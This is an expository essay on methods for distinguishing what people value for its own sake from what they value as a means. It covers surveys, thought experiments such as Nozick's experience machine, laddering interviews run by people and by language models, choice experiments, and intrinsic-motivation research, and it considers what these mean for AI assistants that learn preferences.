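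Greenberg (2018) reported in a talk that 74 percent of his American sample said they valued their own happiness intrinsically, 69 percent the happiness of people they know, 63 percent being loved and 60 percent people being kind to each other. These answers suggest that most people have several ends, some of which concern other people. Effective altruists' answers stood out for their concern with happiness and suffering in general, but 44 percent of them also said they valued believing true things for its own sake.

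Sixty-two percent of the Americans said they intrinsically valued being trusted. Being trusted is extremely useful, and it is hard to imagine everyone trusting you without getting any help, company or good feeling from it. Some respondents probably did imagine this and still cared about being trusted. Others may have assumed some benefit without noticing, like the man in Greenberg's talk who thinks he values a heap of gold coins for itself but is still assuming he could turn it into a statue of himself.

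Greenberg thinks that most people do not know all of their ends, and that they often keep pursuing a means that no longer serves them, which he calls a value trap. For example, someone who values autonomy may go into finance because money seems like a way to get it, then work so hard for 30 years that he has none. Greenberg says he also misjudged his own values. After reading philosophy, he believed that, for the world at large, he cared only about happiness and suffering, but he later decided that he also cared about truth and about not doing great harm on the way to helping people. He bases his claim on examples like these. The quiz results show that many people struggle with the concept, but the study did not check the answers of those who passed against anything else, so it gives no estimate of how often people mistake a means for an end.

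The wording of the items also matters. For *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019), Clearer Thinking asked 321 Americans about 92 possible intrinsic values in 22 categories. Conservatism correlated with valuing spirituality (0.49), and progressivism with valuing diversity (0.38) and freedom (0.34). Clearer Thinking noted that its freedom items were about personal autonomy, and that other wordings might have appealed more to conservatives. By the time of its *Your intrinsic values* (2023), 2,106 people had finished the public version, the Intrinsic Values Test.

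That article illustrates the idea with an invented conversation about a violinist called Jordan, who plays to express emotions, expresses them for catharsis, and wants catharsis because it brings happiness and inner peace. In this example, only happiness and inner peace count as ends. But Jordan may also want to play the violin for its own sake, and the happiness may be part of what it is like to play well. One test would be to offer Jordan the same happiness without the violin.

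### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment that works as a removal test, taking away everything except experience. Scientists offer to connect you to a machine that will give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, and you won't know that they aren't real. Nozick thought that most people would refuse, and that they would be right to, because they care about actually doing things and not only about the experience of doing them.

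When philosophers ask the public, most people do refuse the machine, but their reasons may have nothing to do with valuing reality. They may doubt that the machine works, worry about who will look after their children, or prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

Felipe De Brigard tested the last possibility in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and that they could now leave. Each of three groups of 24 got a different description of life outside:

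| Real life outside the machine | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| No description | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If the refusals in Nozick's version came from a strong wish to live in reality, most of the second and third groups should have left, but about half stayed. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still interprets the results as evidence that status quo bias and risk aversion may drive people's answers.

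In the reversed version, leaving the machine means losing everyone you have known, or thought you knew. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this loss, rather than a general dislike of change, could explain why people stay. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, agreed that the alternative scenarios also produce biased answers and tried to build one with less bias. His respondents advised a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. The stranger had had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55 percent thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16 percent who would connect in Nozick's version. Weijers attributed about 16 points of that 40-point difference to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for someone else and 12 to removing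 the status quo.

So status quo bias explains some of the change that Weijers found, but less than a third of it. About 45 percent of his respondents still chose the less pleasant real life for the stranger, even with no familiar life of their own to protect, so his result doesn't show that people want only good experiences. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 percent of their respondents would connect to the machine, while 53 percent would take a pill with similar effects on their experience. People who take a pill can go on living among real people, which may be part of what those who refused the machine cared about.

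Some philosophers reply that untrained respondents are bad at accepting the terms of a thought experiment, and that experts' answers deserve more weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the expertise objection. It may be fair if the question is what makes a life good, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what ordinary people value, since experts' answers only show what experts value.

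### Do people know their own reasons?

All these methods assume that people can report why they want things, which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson disputed in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour often cannot directly observe its causes and instead rely on a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would. If they are right, the woman who linked crisps to self-esteem may have been giving her culture's usual account of why women want to be thin.

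The shoppers in the stocking study presumably did know that they wanted good stockings, so the study doesn't show that people are ignorant of their ends. The shoppers just didn't know why they had chosen one of four identical pairs. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately on what they are attending to at the time, and much less accurately when they explain themselves afterwards. An interviewer who asks Alice about her dinner while she is choosing it should therefore get a more accurate answer than one who asks a month later.

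People may also have no settled preference to report. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic came to think that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that different ways of asking lead them to construct different ones. Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to consult and instead improvise. He draws on experiments in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down.

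Baruch Fischhoff suggested that people hold some basic values firmly but have to work out what those values imply for unfamiliar questions. On this view, a person may be sure that she cares about her children but have no ready opinion on how much she would pay for a quieter street. Weishut's finding that teachers rated values the same way under two phrasings is consistent with this view. So is the experiment in which social security numbers changed what people would pay, because the same people still consistently offered more for the better of two wines. But a question about wanting money that can never buy anything is also unfamiliar, so even people with firm values may be improvising when they answer it. Researchers can check for this by asking again some weeks later in different words and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

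### Interviews by language models

Laddering takes a trained interviewer an hour per person, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2022 Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche reported that people interviewed by their chatbot, Ladderbot, gave twice as many answers and that the answers were about 30 percent longer (KIT, *New Publication in IJHCS*, 2022). A longer ladder isn't necessarily more accurate, as the example of the man with the wine cooler shows.

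In December 2025, Anthropic had a version of its AI model Claude interview 80,508 users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible. Many people first talked about productivity and then about something else. A wish to automate emails turned out to be a wish for more time with family, and an office worker in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Claude classified 11 percent of people as mainly wanting free time and 19 percent as mainly wanting to do better or more meaningful work.

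One extra question changed what many people seemed to want, which is useful to know for anyone building an assistant from people's first requests. But asking what a wish would make possible invites people to treat it as a means, and someone who loves her work may mention her family out of politeness. Some answers also seem to name a means rather than something valued for itself. Claude put 10 percent of people under financial independence, which most of them presumably want for what it would let them do.

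*LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) measured how often language models stop an interview too early. The study used 216 simulated interviews about software designs, in which four models questioned scripted respondents. The respondents were either reluctant or terse, and they gave their final answer only if the interviewer's questions built on what they had already said. The interviews reached an end point 99.1 percent of the time but the right final answer only 81.0 percent of the time. When they missed it, the interviewer had typically accepted an intermediate answer as the last one. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 asked terse respondents a series of whys, it always finished in the minimum number of turns but got the right answer in six interviews out of nine. The "values" at the top of these ladders were software requirements, not personal ends, and with a real person there is no script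 to check the answer against. But an interviewer that stops halfway up a person's ladder makes the same error as a reward model that rewards a means.

A language model can also infer people's values without asking about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, then had a language model predict their answers to Schwartz's later 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, though the model overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The questionnaire doesn't separate ends from means, so even perfect predictions wouldn't have shown which values people held for their own sake.

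Interviews are most useful for preference inference when they ask about a situation that the data do not contain. The worker's choices fit reward function A (money only for the holiday) and B (money partly for itself) equally well, so watching her go to work for another ten years would not help tell them apart. Suppose an assistant initially gives A and B equal probability and asks her whether she would still want the money if she could never spend it. Suppose 80 percent of people with reward function A would say no, and 30 percent of people with B would also say no because they misjudge themselves or misunderstand the question. If she says no, the probability of A rises from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 percent.

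A second no would raise the figure to about 88 percent if errors in the two answers were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since someone who misunderstood the question once is likely to misunderstand it again, and an assistant that ignored this would become too confident. The assistant would also need to know the error rates, which it can't learn from interviews alone. Researchers could estimate them by asking people what they would do if a means stopped working and comparing the answers with what people do when it actually stops.

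## Stated trade-offs compared with actual choices

People who rate one value at a time can give everything a high mark. Economists get around this by describing two options, each better in a different way, and asking which one a person would choose. Such hypothetical choices have an advantage over real ones for telling ends from means, because the researcher can ask people to imagine that one thing improves while everything it normally leads to stays the same. The drawback is that people don't experience the consequences of their answers.

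### Choosing against one's own happiness

If people want sleep, money and status only because they bring happiness, they should choose whichever option they expect to make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this on 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, respondents compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that allowed only 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

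Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. When they differed in the job scenario, they nearly always differed in the same direction:

| Group | Same job in both answers | Happier with more sleep, would choose more money | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Telephone sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Seven scenarios offered more money at the cost of something else, such as free time, a shorter commute or living near friends. In all seven, more people chose the option with more money than expected it to make them happier. The gap was wider when students compared following their passion with a more practical career. Thirty-five percent expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, and only 3 percent said the opposite. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also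 offered a choice between a free apple and a free orange, which they expected to depend almost entirely on happiness. People's choices differed from their predictions of happiness only 5 percent of the time, and in no particular direction.

The students also said which option would be better for eleven other aspects of their lives. If someone wants a sense of purpose only because it makes her happy, then once we know how happy she expects to be with each option, knowing which one she thinks would give her more purpose should not help predict her choice. It did help, as did knowing about control over one's life, family happiness and social status. Predicted happiness still mattered most: one extra point on its seven-point scale was associated with 0.46 extra points on a six-point scale of choice, compared with 0.12 for purpose, 0.08 each for control and family happiness, and 0.06 for status.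 Adding all eleven aspects to the model raised the share of variation in choices it explained from 38 to 41 percent overall, but from 24 to 37 percent for the choice between passion and career.

So these students did not seem to want purpose or family happiness merely as a means to their own happiness. They could still have wanted them as a means to something not on the list. When asked to explain themselves, many mentioned giving up short-lived happiness for long-term career success, and a career is useful for many things. The preference for money is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who takes the better-paid job and expects to be less happy in it may want money for its own sake, or she may want it to pay for her brother's education.

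The differences do not seem to come mainly from carelessness or weak will. Only 7 percent of students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake. Some respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and this differed from their expected choice in 28 percent of cases. The main results held when that answer was used instead. However, asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the gap, which averaged 10.8 percentage points with this method and 7.4 when different people answered each question.

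### Medical students rank their futures

*Using emotion to guide decisions* describes a real choice of this kind, the residency match for medical students in the United States. After interviews, final-year students rank the hospital training programmes they would like to join, the programmes rank the students, and a central service pairs them up. Students must then attend the programme they get, typically for three to seven years. Economists designed the procedure so that applicants generally do best by ranking programmes in their true order of preference, which makes the rankings unusually good evidence of what they prefer.

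*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 561 students who had just submitted their rankings of training programmes. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the students came from 23 schools and described what they expected from each of their top four programmes, including its prestige, their social life, their anxiety, and their happiness during and after training. Their rankings matched their predictions of happiness and life satisfaction about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Some students gave priority to prestige or to where their spouse wanted to live.

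Benjamin and colleagues used the rankings to calculate how much of one feature, such as prestige, students would give up for more of another. When they repeated the calculation with predicted happiness in place of the rankings, the answers differed substantially. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the rankings. The gap between choice and happiness in the earlier surveys was therefore not just a result of asking about imaginary jobs.

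But these real choices are harder to interpret because a prestigious programme may also offer better teaching and lead to better jobs. No hospital can offer a student prestige without those benefits, so her ranking does not show whether she wants to be admired or wants the career that admiration brings.

### 126 aspects of life

Hypothetical choices can separate things that always come together in practice. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare 126 aspects of life, from "Your children's health" to "You being a winner in life". Respondents, recruited on Mechanical Turk, first rated their own lives over the past year on each aspect, from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest possible). They then chose between small changes from those levels. Someone who had rated her physical health at 58 and her enjoyment of life at 68 might choose between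 raising the first to 62 and the second to 73. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, chosen at random, and in about half the questions both aspects got worse instead of better.

The aim was to estimate marginal utility, which is how much a small improvement in something is worth to a person, given what she already has. If one more point of an aspect is worth M and the option offers Δ points, the option is worth about M × Δ. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that people usually pick the option with the larger product but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing option 1 is then

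Φ[(ln(M₁Δ₁) − ln(M₂Δ₂)) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ measures how erratic the person's answers are.

Suppose a point of physical health is worth 3 to Alice and a point of enjoyment is worth 1, with σ equal to 1. She chooses between 2 more points of health, worth 6, and 4 more points of enjoyment, worth 4. The difference in logarithms is ln(6/4), or about 0.41, so she picks health about 66 percent of the time. She picks health half the time if the enjoyment option rises to 6 points, which makes the two options equal in value, and about 39 percent of the time if it rises to 8. From many such choices, a researcher can work out that she would trade one point of health for three of enjoyment.

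Respondents gave the most weight to family, money and health. In the May 2025 version, a point of "Your children's health" was worth 67 times as much to parents as a point of the average aspect. Most other leading aspects were worth 5 to 20 times the average, while happiness, life satisfaction and similar measures were worth about 1.6 to 2 times the average. Status, virtues such as generosity, and the state of the wider world ranked near the bottom.

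These figures depend on what a "point" means. Benjamin and colleagues give the analogy that whether people value grapes more than watermelons depends on whether one compares them by the piece or by the pound. They recalculated the figures using the typical spread of people's ratings as the unit and got almost exactly the same ranking.

A later revision changed the emphasis more than the findings. The first version highlighted 3,358 respondents and over a million choices, but its main estimates already came from 574,282 choices made by the 896 people who had answered questions on every aspect. The revision describes only this group. The first version also suggested that theories of well-being overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. In the revision, Benjamin and colleagues call both important but still find that people would gain more from a small improvement in family life, health or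 financial security.

### Did respondents hold everything else fixed?

Benjamin and colleagues say they asked about ends, such as financial security and happiness, rather than means, such as income. Their approach builds on *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which proposed a theory in which what people want depends on a set of "fundamental aspects" of well-being. But listing an aspect does not make it an end. Most people presumably want financial security at least partly because it protects other things, such as their home and their sleep. Another listed aspect, having enough money to pay for the healthcare and medicines one's family needs, is a means almost by definition.

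The instructions are better evidence than the choice of items, because they amount to a removal test. The *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions respondents read, under which each option changes only one aspect of life over the next year and everything else stays the same. Someone who wants financial security only to avoid worry should give it no value, since her worry would not change. If respondents followed the instructions, the high value they gave to financial security would suggest that they want it at least partly for its own sake.

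Consistent choices probably don't show whether respondents imagined one aspect of their lives changing while the others stayed fixed. Suppose someone values a point of financial security at 1 in itself, and each point of worry avoided at 4. A point of security normally also brings half a point less worry. If she follows the instructions and holds worry fixed, she answers as if security were worth 1. If she can't help imagining that she would worry less, she answers as if it were worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Her choices would be equally consistent either way. In pilot tests, some people objected that certain choices made no sense, and Benjamin and colleagues turned the common objections into a list of reasons that later respondents could tick. One was that two aspects "go hand in hand", so that one can't change without the other. Respondents who tick it are reporting that they cannot carry out the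 removal test. Others may have the same difficulty without noticing it.

The instructions also don't tell respondents to ignore effects on later years, such as the savings that a year of better finances might leave. In a later part of the survey, Benjamin and colleagues added 130 aspects that they expected people to value "either directly or indirectly", where "indirectly" means that the aspect helps to produce others. They evidently did not think that everything people value highly in these questions has to be an end.

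For aspects such as national politics or trust between strangers, respondents also had to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two planets that differed in only one respect, and to ignore the effect on everyone else, because both planets would exist whatever they chose. This cleverly removes other people's welfare from the question, but it also makes the low values for such aspects weak evidence of how much people care about strangers. In the May 2025 version, Benjamin and colleagues took the low values to suggest that altruistic concerns carry less weight than family and security, but respondents who followed the instructions had left most of their altruism out of their answers.

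Even with perfect answers, marginal utility would not measure how much people value something for its own sake. A healthy woman who would give almost anything to keep her health may still give little for another point of it, and so may a man who does not care about health. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to think of people who don't want more of an aspect, and to judge whether those people already had plenty of it or did not value it. For aspects where having plenty was the main reason, people with low levels tended to want an improvement much more than people with high levels. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect what people are short of.

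A simpler choice can better test whether people value one thing only as a means to another. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between two lives of equal length, one happy but in poor physical health and the other in excellent health but not happy. If people wanted health only because it makes them happy, they would have no reason to choose the second life. About half the answers favoured it, counting versions of the question that replaced happiness with life satisfaction or a feeling that life is worthwhile.

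In case some respondents did not believe that anyone could be happy in poor health, Adler and colleagues told a random half of them that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This made the happy life somewhat more popular, but respondents' own health mattered much more, and those in worse health were more likely to choose happiness. The result is fairly good evidence that many people want health for more than their own happiness. It doesn't show that they want health for its own sake, since they may want it as a means to something other than happiness, such as looking after their children.

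### Saying the respectable thing

Children's health ranked first in the survey, and having a higher income than one's neighbours ranked near the bottom. The ranking also roughly matches how much people would like to be seen to care about each aspect. To check whether this affected the ranking, Benjamin and colleagues asked a group of respondents whether someone would play down wanting each aspect because openly wanting it might look bad. Aspects that people would be embarrassed to want did rank lower. The fitted difference between the most and least embarrassing aspects was 2.69 on the logarithmic scale, which means the least embarrassing aspect was worth about 15 times as much.

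Embarrassment accounted for only 15 percent of the variation between aspects. When Benjamin and colleagues removed the part of each estimate that embarrassment could predict, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.94). Generosity and doing one's duty also finished 107th and 103rd out of 126, lower than one would expect if people were mainly trying to look good.

The correction may well go too far. Parents really do care about their children's health, even though others also approve of it, so removing everything that goes with approval removes some of what they really want. In the revision, Benjamin and colleagues therefore give a range of estimates, from one that takes the answers at face value to one that they think probably overcorrects. The correction could also miss some exaggeration, because the question is about hiding shameful wants, and people may exaggerate respectable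 ones for different reasons.

### When words and actions disagree

People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real, a pattern economists call hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined the results of many experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of only 1.35. The median is much lower than the average because a few very large overstatements pull the average up.

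Exaggeration distorts a comparison less when both options are hypothetical, since an exaggeration that applies equally to both cancels out. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder with beef steaks of different quality. People overstated what they would pay for a steak, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better one did not differ detectably from the extra amount they actually paid. Whether the same holds for trading a sense of purpose against financial security is much less certain, because neither is sold, so stated choices can't be checked against purchases.

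Actual choices can also be hard to interpret, because they can conflict with one another. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier reported in 2006 that gym members on monthly contracts of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Signing up suggests that they wanted to exercise a lot, but staying at home suggests that they didn't. Both are actual choices with money at stake, so trusting choices over statements doesn't settle which one reflects what they wanted.

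Real choices can also rest on mistaken beliefs. *Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout* states its main finding in its title and draws on two graduating classes at a Californian university. If a student overlooks what will exhaust her, her ranking of programs does not show that she doesn't mind exhaustion, even though it commits her for years.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguished the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests. They wrote that the two tend to differ when people choose passively, when the decision is complex, when they have little experience of it, when someone is marketing to them, and when costs and benefits come at different times. Pension saving meets several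 of these conditions. Many more employees save when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up, yet having to fill in a form probably doesn't change how much they want to be comfortable in old age.

Beshears and colleagues recommended combining several kinds of evidence, including what people choose after they have had time to learn, what they choose when they have to make an active decision, and what they say they want. This is sensible advice for identifying people's normative preferences, which reflect what is good for them overall, but those preferences are not the same as ends. Suppose the Alice who dislikes vegetables says in the morning that she will eat them, and then has ice cream at dinner. Her morning statement may be the better guide to her interests, but she wanted the vegetables as a means to health, whereas she enjoys the ice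 cream for itself. To see that she values both health and ice cream, a researcher would have to consider her statement and her dinner together, rather than dismiss the dinner as a lapse.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took a more cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They noted that choices can depend on conditions that seem irrelevant to a person's welfare, such as which option is the default or when the person has to decide. They proposed calling one option better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever those conditions are. By this standard, neither of Alice's dinners is better than the other. But if there is independent evidence that she misunderstood her options on one of the occasions, the analyst can set that choice aside and rank the dinners by the other.

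Because of this caution, Bernheim and Rangel's standard leaves many comparisons unanswered. It also does not help separate ends from means. The worker who always spends her pay on a holiday chooses work every time, so by this standard work is unambiguously better for her than staying at home. This does not show whether she wants the money only for the holiday or partly for its own sake.

Whether to rely on stated trade-offs or actual choices depends on what a researcher needs to know. Few measures are better than a student's submitted ranking for predicting which programme she will join. But to find out whether she wants prestige for its own sake, a researcher has to separate prestige from the career it brings. If nobody can do that in practice, a hypothetical question may be the only option.

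### When choosing matters in itself

All these methods treat a choice as a way of getting an outcome. Bernheim, Kristy Kim and Dmitry Taubinsky argue that people may also care about the experience of choosing. They may feel guilt or pride about what they chose, enjoy deciding for themselves, or find the responsibility a burden. If so, the same outcome can be better or worse for a person depending on who chose it.

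They use an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She does not want to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing when she could have shared. To put numbers on it, suppose the sum is $10, each dollar she keeps is worth 1 point to her, and the guilt of keeping everything costs her 8 points:

| | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
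|---|---|---|
| Norma keeps $10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 |
| Each gets $5 | 5 | 5 |

Norma splits $10 equally with a friend when the decision is hers. A planner who concluded from this that she prefers an equal split would give her $5, but she would have been happier if the planner had given her all $10. Her friend would not have been, and a planner should care about that too. Watching Norma divide more sums of money would not reveal the mistake, because she is the one deciding each time.

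A gift that looks like generosity for its own sake may be a means of avoiding guilt or disapproval. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave instead, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. About a third took the $9. Someone who cared only about money would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have money would have stayed and shared it. Those who left seem to have paid to escape the situation.

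The same problem arises for an AI system that learns from people's choices and then makes choices for them. Suppose Alice picks out a book for her sister's birthday every year, and her assistant learns to predict which one she will pick. If the assistant starts ordering the books itself, her sister gets the same book she would have gotten anyway, but Alice loses the pleasure of choosing it. The assistant could not have learned this from its record of past presents, because Alice chose all of them. It could ask her beforehand whether she wants to hand over the task, but she might say yes because she is busy and later miss choosing. It would learn more by ordering the present one year, letting her choose the next, and asking her each time how she felt.

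## Self-determination theory and its experiments

If Alice misses choosing her sister's present herself, self-determination theorists would explain this by her need for autonomy. They think everyone has this need, along with needs for competence (feeling effective) and relatedness. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) also count acting on one's own values as autonomy, and they compare the three needs to nutrients, which people must have to do well.

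Deci, Ryan and their colleagues also place people's reasons for acting on a scale from external to intrinsic motivation. At the external end, a woman might go running because her insurer pays her to. Further along, she runs because she would feel ashamed if she didn't, then because she thinks her health is important, and then because keeping fit is part of who she thinks she is. At the intrinsic end, she runs because she enjoys it.

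Only the woman who enjoys running clearly wants to run for its own sake. But psychologists mainly divide this scale earlier, between controlled motivation (pay and shame) and autonomous motivation (everything from caring about health to enjoyment). A woman who would stop running if it did nothing for her health still counts as autonomously motivated. A high score for autonomous motivation shows that she endorses what she is doing, but she may still be doing it purely as a means.

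### The free-choice measure

In the 1960s most psychologists who studied rewards were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by reward and punishment. They expected people to do more of an activity while they were being paid for it, and to return gradually to their earlier level after the payments stopped. Deci suspected that people would end up doing less than before they were paid. Someone who had solved puzzles for fun might come to see the money as the reason for solving them, and would have no reason left when the payments stopped.

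To test this, Deci needed a way to measure interest without asking people about it. His free-choice measure applies the removal test to behaviour. The experimenter leaves a person alone with the activity and some alternatives, offers no reward for continuing, and records how long the person continues.

Edward Deci reported three experiments in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971). In the best known, 24 students came to three sessions on different days and assembled blocks into shapes. In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left for eight minutes. The students could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, while he secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, he paid half of the students $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told those students that there was no money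 left.

According to Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the study, the paid students spent roughly 3.5 to 4 of the eight minutes on puzzles at first, 5 minutes on the day they were paid, and 2.5 to 3 minutes afterwards. Zviran reports that the unpaid students played for as long at the end as at the start, or slightly longer, while Ryan and colleagues describe a small decline. In both accounts the paid students' time fell by more, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant.

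The other two experiments were no larger. One compared two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved. He took speed as a sign of interest, though a writer may work fast just to finish sooner. The third experiment repeated the puzzle study with praise in place of money, and the students who received praise stayed interested while the others lost interest. Ryan and colleagues, who work within the theory themselves, call the 1971 findings "relatively shaky" and doubt that a leading journal would publish them today.

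Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better test in 1973, with 51 preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were among the things the children could play with in their classroom. Those who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 percent of their time drawing, compared with 17 percent for those who had received nothing and 18 percent for those who had received a surprise certificate. Drawing in order to get a certificate apparently made the children less interested in drawing, while getting one unexpectedly did not.

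Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello used the same approach in 2008 to ask why toddlers help people. When an adult dropped something, children of about 20 months tried to help nearly 90 percent of the time. Some of them got a cube that worked a jingling toy each time they helped, and these children later helped less than those who had received thanks or no response. Warneken and Tomasello took this as a sign that the toddlers had been intrinsically motivated to help, since the reward couldn't have weakened a motive they didn't have. The result suggests that the toddlers had some reason to help besides toys, but it doesn't show that they wanted the adult to get the object for the adult's sake, because they may have enjoyed joining in.

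Persistence in a free-choice period can overstate or understate how much people enjoy an activity for its own sake. Deci's students knew that more puzzles were coming after the break, so some may have been practising. People who see a puzzle as a test of their ability may also keep working at it to prove something to themselves, without enjoying it. But a student who puts down the blocks and picks up a magazine may like puzzles very much and like the magazine slightly more. The measure shows how attractive an activity is compared with whatever else is in the room.

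### How much harm rewards do

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined 128 studies. They separated rewards for working on a task at all, for finishing it and for doing it well. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated the exercise with 142 laboratory experiments. Both measured effects as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations:

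| Reward | Free choice, 1999 | Free choice, 2023 | Reported interest, 1999 | Reported interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | no clear effect |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | no clear effect | +0.11 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

If persistence follows a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 means that about 66 percent of unrewarded people persist longer than the average rewarded person, compared with 50 percent if rewards had no effect. The two groups therefore overlap a great deal, and many people who have been paid to do puzzles keep doing them without pay.

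Deci's explanation is that a reward can both control people and inform them. Paying people for each puzzle makes them feel controlled, which reduces their sense of autonomy. People learn from praise that they are good at puzzles, which increases their sense of competence. This fits the finding that rewards do little harm when people don't expect them, or get them just for turning up. It also fits a 1983 experiment by Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner, in which praise increased interest only when it didn't sound controlling.

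The psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce, however, concluded from their own 1994 meta-analysis that rewards did minimal harm to intrinsic motivation, and in 1996 Robert Eisenberger and Cameron called the harm largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed. According to Ryan and colleagues, it contained wrong numbers and misclassified studies. They add that nobody significantly challenged the 1999 results, but Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce published another meta-analysis in 2001 that reached a different conclusion.

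Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated dull tasks from interesting ones. On dull tasks, people who had received rewards did more in the free-choice period than people who hadn't. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards reduced free-choice persistence when people expected them and the rewards depended only loosely on performance. So both camps find harm in cases like Deci's puzzles, where people are paid for an activity they already enjoy. They still disagree about pay for good performance, which Cameron and colleagues found harmless or even helpful. Separating dull tasks from interesting ones makes sense for telling ends from means, because a reward can't reduce interest in a task if the person had none to begin with.

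It is less clear that the drop in persistence reflects a loss of interest. If payment made the puzzles less interesting or enjoyable, people should say they like them less, but payment has little or no effect on what they say. They may not have noticed the change. Or they may like puzzles as much as ever but now think of them as work, just as a translator who loves translating may still refuse to do it for free on a Sunday.

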